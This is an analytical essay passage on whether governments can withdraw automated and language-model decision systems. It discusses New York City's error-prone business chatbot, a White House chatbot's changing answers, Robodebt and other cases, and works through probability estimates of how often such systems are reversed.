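Withdrawals of language-model systems are the most direct evidence on whether only crude systems can be undone, and New York City's is well documented. In autumn 2023 Mayor Eric Adams's administration released a chatbot, built on Microsoft's cloud platform, to help business owners understand the city's rules. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that when its reporters and those of another newsroom, THE CITY, tested the chatbot in 2024, it told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips. It also suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers and that shops could refuse cash, both contrary to the rules, and it failed to give the correct minimum wage.

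Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* that the city was keeping the chatbot online in April 2024 despite the criticism. Mayor Adams promised to fix the problems and make it the best chatbot in the world. Officials added a warning against treating its answers as legal advice, improved some of them and apparently narrowed the range of questions it would take.

Zohran Mamdani became mayor on 1 January 2026 and had to close a $12 billion budget gap. A member of his transition team who had seen the newspaper reports suggested cutting the chatbot as a possible saving. By 4 February the city had taken it down, with a notice that the "beta test has ended." VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC’s Troubled Chatbot* called this a "swift banishment", which is true counting from when Mamdani took office, but the removal took 22 months counting from April 2024.

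The money saved can't have been much of a reason for dropping the chatbot, though it was the official one. Mamdani put the cost at around half a million dollars, about 0.004% of the budget gap, and said that cutting it wouldn't close the gap. The chatbot was a convenient example of his predecessor's waste. As with Robodebt, the people who had publicly defended the system were slow to give it up, and Mamdani had no such record to protect.

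New York's withdrawal of its chatbot shows that a government can withdraw a language model, so the technology itself isn't a barrier. It is much weaker evidence about whether delegation can be undone, because the chatbot only gave advice and made no decisions about anyone. Visitors could go back to the city's website. The chatbot was also a small part of a program for moving city services online, on which the city had already spent $100 million, with another $81 million requested, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*. The auditors judged that the city had managed the program poorly. The chatbot cost about half a percent of what the city had spent on the program, and dropping it was easier than dropping the whole program would be.

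The White House's new chatbot changed much faster. Donald Trump launched it on America.gov on 29 September 2026. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reported that it at first contradicted some of his claims, including that he had won the 2020 election. On the first day, it answered a question about voter fraud by citing official assessments that had found no fraud large enough to change the result. When asked again the next day, it said it did not comment on past elections. NDTV's *US Government's New AI Chatbot Pulls Back From Debunking Trump* adds that it continued to contradict him about inflation, and that it was unclear whether the administration had changed its settings. A White House official said only that the site would continue to be updated.

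If officials did change it, they took one day to correct something that embarrassed the government, compared with 22 months for something that misled shopkeepers. The comparison is a little unfair, because restricting one topic takes less work than making every answer about city law correct. But it does illustrate the control that Kulveit and colleagues expect rulers to gain from AI, since a press officer told to stop citing election records could refuse or resign, and either would make the news.

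### What better systems would change

#### Seeing the error

Reporters found the errors in New York's chatbot because it was open to the public, so they could ask it questions they already knew the answers to. Outsiders can't do that with a system that only officials use, which Johnson and colleagues identify as a serious obstacle to independent audits. Campaigners sometimes found a way around this. In Missouri, home-care nurses working with legal-aid groups and researchers filled in the assessment for 1,200 patients so that the group could estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect the patients' care. Whether people can see a system's errors therefore depends heavily on access, which a government can grant as easily to a complicated system as to a simple one.

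Better systems would still make errors harder to spot, because the errors would be fewer and look more reasonable. The Los Angeles caseworkers in the 2026 chatbot experiment already struggled to tell good suggestions from bad ones, and a claimant usually knows the rules less well than a caseworker does. Johnson and colleagues also describe a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that the software company Epic supplied to several hundred American hospitals. Patients could hardly have noticed its flaws. Independent investigators found them, and Epic responded by releasing a second version with completely different inputs and a different target. This supports the pessimist's view, because finding hidden faults in a complex system led to its repair and not its withdrawal.

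Claimants may also get better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI often helps defenders more than attackers in computer security, because defenders can search their own systems for faults first. By analogy, a claimant could ask an AI system to check a benefit decision against the rules. Kulveit and colleagues expect this too, but see it as part of the problem, since people would then depend on one machine to question another. The two groups disagree about whether a woman who wins her money back with an argument she can't follow has kept any control over the decision. She would still have her money, which many Dutch parents waited years to get back.

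#### The number of victims

A system that settles a million cases a year harms 200,000 people if it gets 20% of them wrong, and 5,000 if it gets 0.5% wrong. The lower error rate is a good reason to keep the system, but it also makes a campaign to reverse a bad decision much harder to organise.

The type of error matters as well as the number. Every averaged debt in Australia had the same flaw, so a concession about one woman's debt undermined hundreds of thousands of others. A system that weighs dozens of details in each file may go wrong for different reasons each time, in which case every claimant would have to prove a separate mistake. The aged-care tool is a small-scale example, with about 1% of people asking for a review and each review depending on one person's needs.

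Better AI might make the victims more numerous and more alike if many agencies buy the same model. A single flaw could then affect all of those agencies, and the people it harms would again have a common case.

#### Courts

Judges mostly ask whether a decision is lawful, and an accurate system can be unlawful. Even a perfect income-matching program would have needed a statute authorizing it. Pessimists usually cite opacity as a reason delegation can't be undone, but it can also hurt a system in court. It was the main reason judges in The Hague rejected the SyRI legislation, and the objection is stronger against a large neural network than against a table of risk factors.

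Regulators have stopped machine-learning systems too. Johnson and colleagues cite the US Federal Trade Commission, which banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years because of the risk to customers. But Rite Aid is a company, and a regulator may find it harder to give orders to a ministry.

Better performance is more likely to help a system in parliament than in court. A minister can more easily ask for legal authority if the software works, and once the legislature has granted it, claimants can no longer argue that the system lacks legal authority, which is the argument that ended Robodebt. Kapoor and Narayanan, discussing the American state's failure to prepare for misuse of AI, write that decades of accumulating veto points have damaged its ability to act. Veto points slow down laws that restore human decisions as well as laws that remove them, so they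 protect whatever is already in place.

#### People who can take over

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of specifying and supervising what AI does, much as many factory workers now monitor machines that do the work their predecessors did by hand. Agencies would still employ people, but those people might not remain able to take over from the AI, since someone who approves a hundred decisions a day isn't practising how to make them. The colonoscopy studies are the best evidence on this, and their results are mixed.

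The engineering safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend include fail-safes, which switch a faulty system to a predefined rule or a fixed action. A benefits office could adopt one without hiring anyone, but it would have to decide what counts as safe. The Dutch office held back new payments until a reviewer was free, which protected the budget but put families at risk. Paying everyone the previous month's amount would protect families but put the budget at risk. Johnson and colleagues suggest that agencies plan and budget for a back-up before they need one.

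More capable systems would make another kind of fallback common. An agency on its third generation of software can respond to a scandal by going back to the second, which restores the service within hours but doesn't return any decisions to people. An agency with excellent back-up software may therefore be harder to move back to human decision-making than one with none.

#### A government that needs consent

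The pessimist's case depends mainly on this condition, and there is very little evidence on it from 2025 and 2026. No government yet gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies or polices its citizens mainly with machines. Robodebt's victims had little economic power even before AI, and a statute and a court protected them. Nobody can tell by examining software whether a government that no longer needed most of its citizens would keep obeying its courts, because that is a question about power.

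### Which reversal would count against the pessimist?

A critic can always call a system crude after it is withdrawn. New York's chatbot used far more advanced technology than Robodebt, but it still gave absurd answers, so a pessimist can call it crude too. Withdrawal itself then becomes proof of crudeness, and no reversal can disprove the claim that only crude systems can be undone.

The claim that the reversed systems were all crude can be tested only if "crude" is defined in advance. If it means simply built, the Dutch and English models are counterexamples. If it means less accurate than the people who would otherwise decide, Robodebt and New York's chatbot qualify, but England's model probably doesn't, because its results were closer to the national pattern of earlier years than the teachers' grades were. Amsterdam's welfare model, which the city also dropped, did about as well as caseworkers.

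A pessimist might fairly predict that no government will withdraw a system that has made a decision for at least five years, does as well as officials on the same files, and has left the agency without enough staff to take over, unless another system is ready to replace it. None of the known cases comes close to meeting all of these conditions, so the prediction remains untested. England's model met the accuracy condition but lasted less than a week after results day. Arkansas had depended on its home-care algorithm for about two years when a court stopped it, and the state replaced it with another standardised method.

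The optimist should make a prediction too. Most of the people affected by Robodebt got their debts after newspapers had exposed its faults, and if that counts as institutions working, it is hard to see what would count as failure. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that many readers find their thesis almost tautological, and that an AI breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make anyone doubt it. To get better evidence, they plan to turn HAL, their project for evaluating AI agents, into an early-warning system that shows when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. But the optimist also needs to track whether institutions correct faulty systems. For governments, the aged-care tool would be a good test. If the assessors still have no override after another federal election, even though the Ombudsman and the Senate have both asked for one, the optimist should count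 that as a failure.

### What three reversals can show about the rate

A rough calculation can test the no-return claim. Suppose governments have run $n$ automated decision systems and each has the same chance $p$ of being one that a government eventually reverses, whatever happens to the others. The chance of at least three reversals is one minus the chances of none, one and two:

$$P(\geq 3) = 1 - (1-p)^n - np(1-p)^{n-1} - \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,p^2(1-p)^{n-2}$$

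With $n = 1{,}000$ and $p = 0.001$, the three terms are about 0.368, 0.368 and 0.184, which leaves 0.08. Nobody has counted the systems, so the total of 1,000 is invented, and the table also includes a smaller and a larger total.

| Systems ever used | Chance if 0.1% are reversible in practice | Chance if 1% are | Chance if 10% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Under 0.1% | 8% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 99.7% | Almost 100% |
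| 10,000 | 99.7% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

With 1,000 systems, at least three reversals are about twelve times as likely at a reversal rate of 1% as at 0.1%. Robodebt, the Dutch model and the English grades therefore count against the most extreme no-return claim, that governments reverse only one system in a thousand. They don't help distinguish a rate of 1% from 10%, because at least three reversals are practically certain at both. Even a 1% rate is far from reassuring, and the three cases are consistent with the claim that governments "almost never" reverse these systems if that means one in a hundred.

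The result depends on the total number of systems, which is unknown. If governments had run 10,000 systems, even a reversal rate of one in a thousand would produce ten reversals on average, and the three famous ones would be unsurprising. The result also depends on the reversals being independent, which they aren't if one scandal tends to bring down other systems. With 1,000 systems and a 0.1% rate, the chance of at least three reversals would rise from 8% to about 28% if they always came in threes, which would weaken the evidence against the no-return claim. The three cases happened in different countries for different reasons, so this correction probably isn't large. Recent systems have also had little time to fail, so the eventual reversal rate would be higher than any count so far suggests.

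The less famous cases are more informative. Redden and colleagues found 31 systems that public bodies had dropped after putting them into use. If there were 1,000 systems in total and each had a 1% chance of being dropped, the chance of 31 or more reversals would be less than one in a million. But their search covered several continents, and if the total there was 10,000, a 1% rate could easily account for the 31.

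### What a replacement does to the total

The net-growth claim is consistent with all of these calculations, since it allows for any number of reversals as long as enough new systems start. Re-delegation reduces the number of new systems needed elsewhere. Suppose a government with 100 systems cancels ten. If every cancelled decision went back to officials for good, the government would need ten new systems elsewhere to return to 100. If it replaced seven of the ten, it would need only three elsewhere.

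Of the seven best-known systems whose aftermath is on record (Robodebt, the Dutch model, SyRI, England's grades, Amsterdam's Smart Check, the Arkansas algorithm and PredPol), five have a successor in the same field. Seven cases that journalists and researchers happened to follow can't give a reliable rate, and some of the successors leave more to human judgment than the systems they replaced. Still, counting reversals without counting replacements overstates how much decision-making people took back from machines.

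A reversal in one place also does little to reduce the supply of these systems elsewhere. Palo Alto and other cities dropped PredPol, but public records later showed that the company still had contracts with dozens of others, many of them previously undisclosed. After a court found Arkansas's use of its home-care algorithm unlawful, the state had to pay the entire settlement, and the outside developer, interRAI, paid nothing. Johnson and colleagues conclude that a developer in that position can keep benefiting from the algorithm elsewhere.

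None of this proves that a ratchet is causing the total to rise. Governments may simply be adopting a useful technology, as they once adopted telephones. Re-delegation is better evidence that the total is growing than of why it is growing. It is a ratchet when an office replaces one algorithm with another because it has lost the people who could do the work, but Australia introduced payroll matching because the data had improved.

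### Why the threshold claim is almost untouched

Evidence changes the odds on a claim only if the claim, when true, makes that evidence more or less likely than it would otherwise be. With $T$ for the threshold claim and $E$ for the three reversals,

$$\frac{P(T \mid E)}{P(\text{not } T \mid E)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(E \mid T)}{P(E \mid \text{not } T)}$$

People who believe in the threshold expect governments to reverse bad systems before the systems reach it, and people who don't believe in it expect reversals too. The last fraction is therefore close to one, so someone who gave the claim an even chance of being true before hearing about Robodebt should still give it about an even chance afterwards.

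The reversals show that, by 2020, Australia, the Netherlands and the UK had not passed a threshold after which delegation could not be undone, at least for the decisions in question. The aged-care tool is hard to remove even though it is a modest set of rules and the government still needs older people's votes, so a delegated decision can be hard to reverse for reasons unrelated to any threshold. If a better system proves hard to remove in 2035, its quality may not be the reason.

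Narayanan and Kapoor also give the optimist little support, because they decline to forecast that far ahead. In their guide, they compare the present with the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have thought about what an industrial society would need but could not have predicted electricity. They expect to revise parts of their view eventually. The threshold claim concerns a state that can run without most of its people and machines that outdo its officials, and those conditions may lie beyond the period they are willing to forecast.
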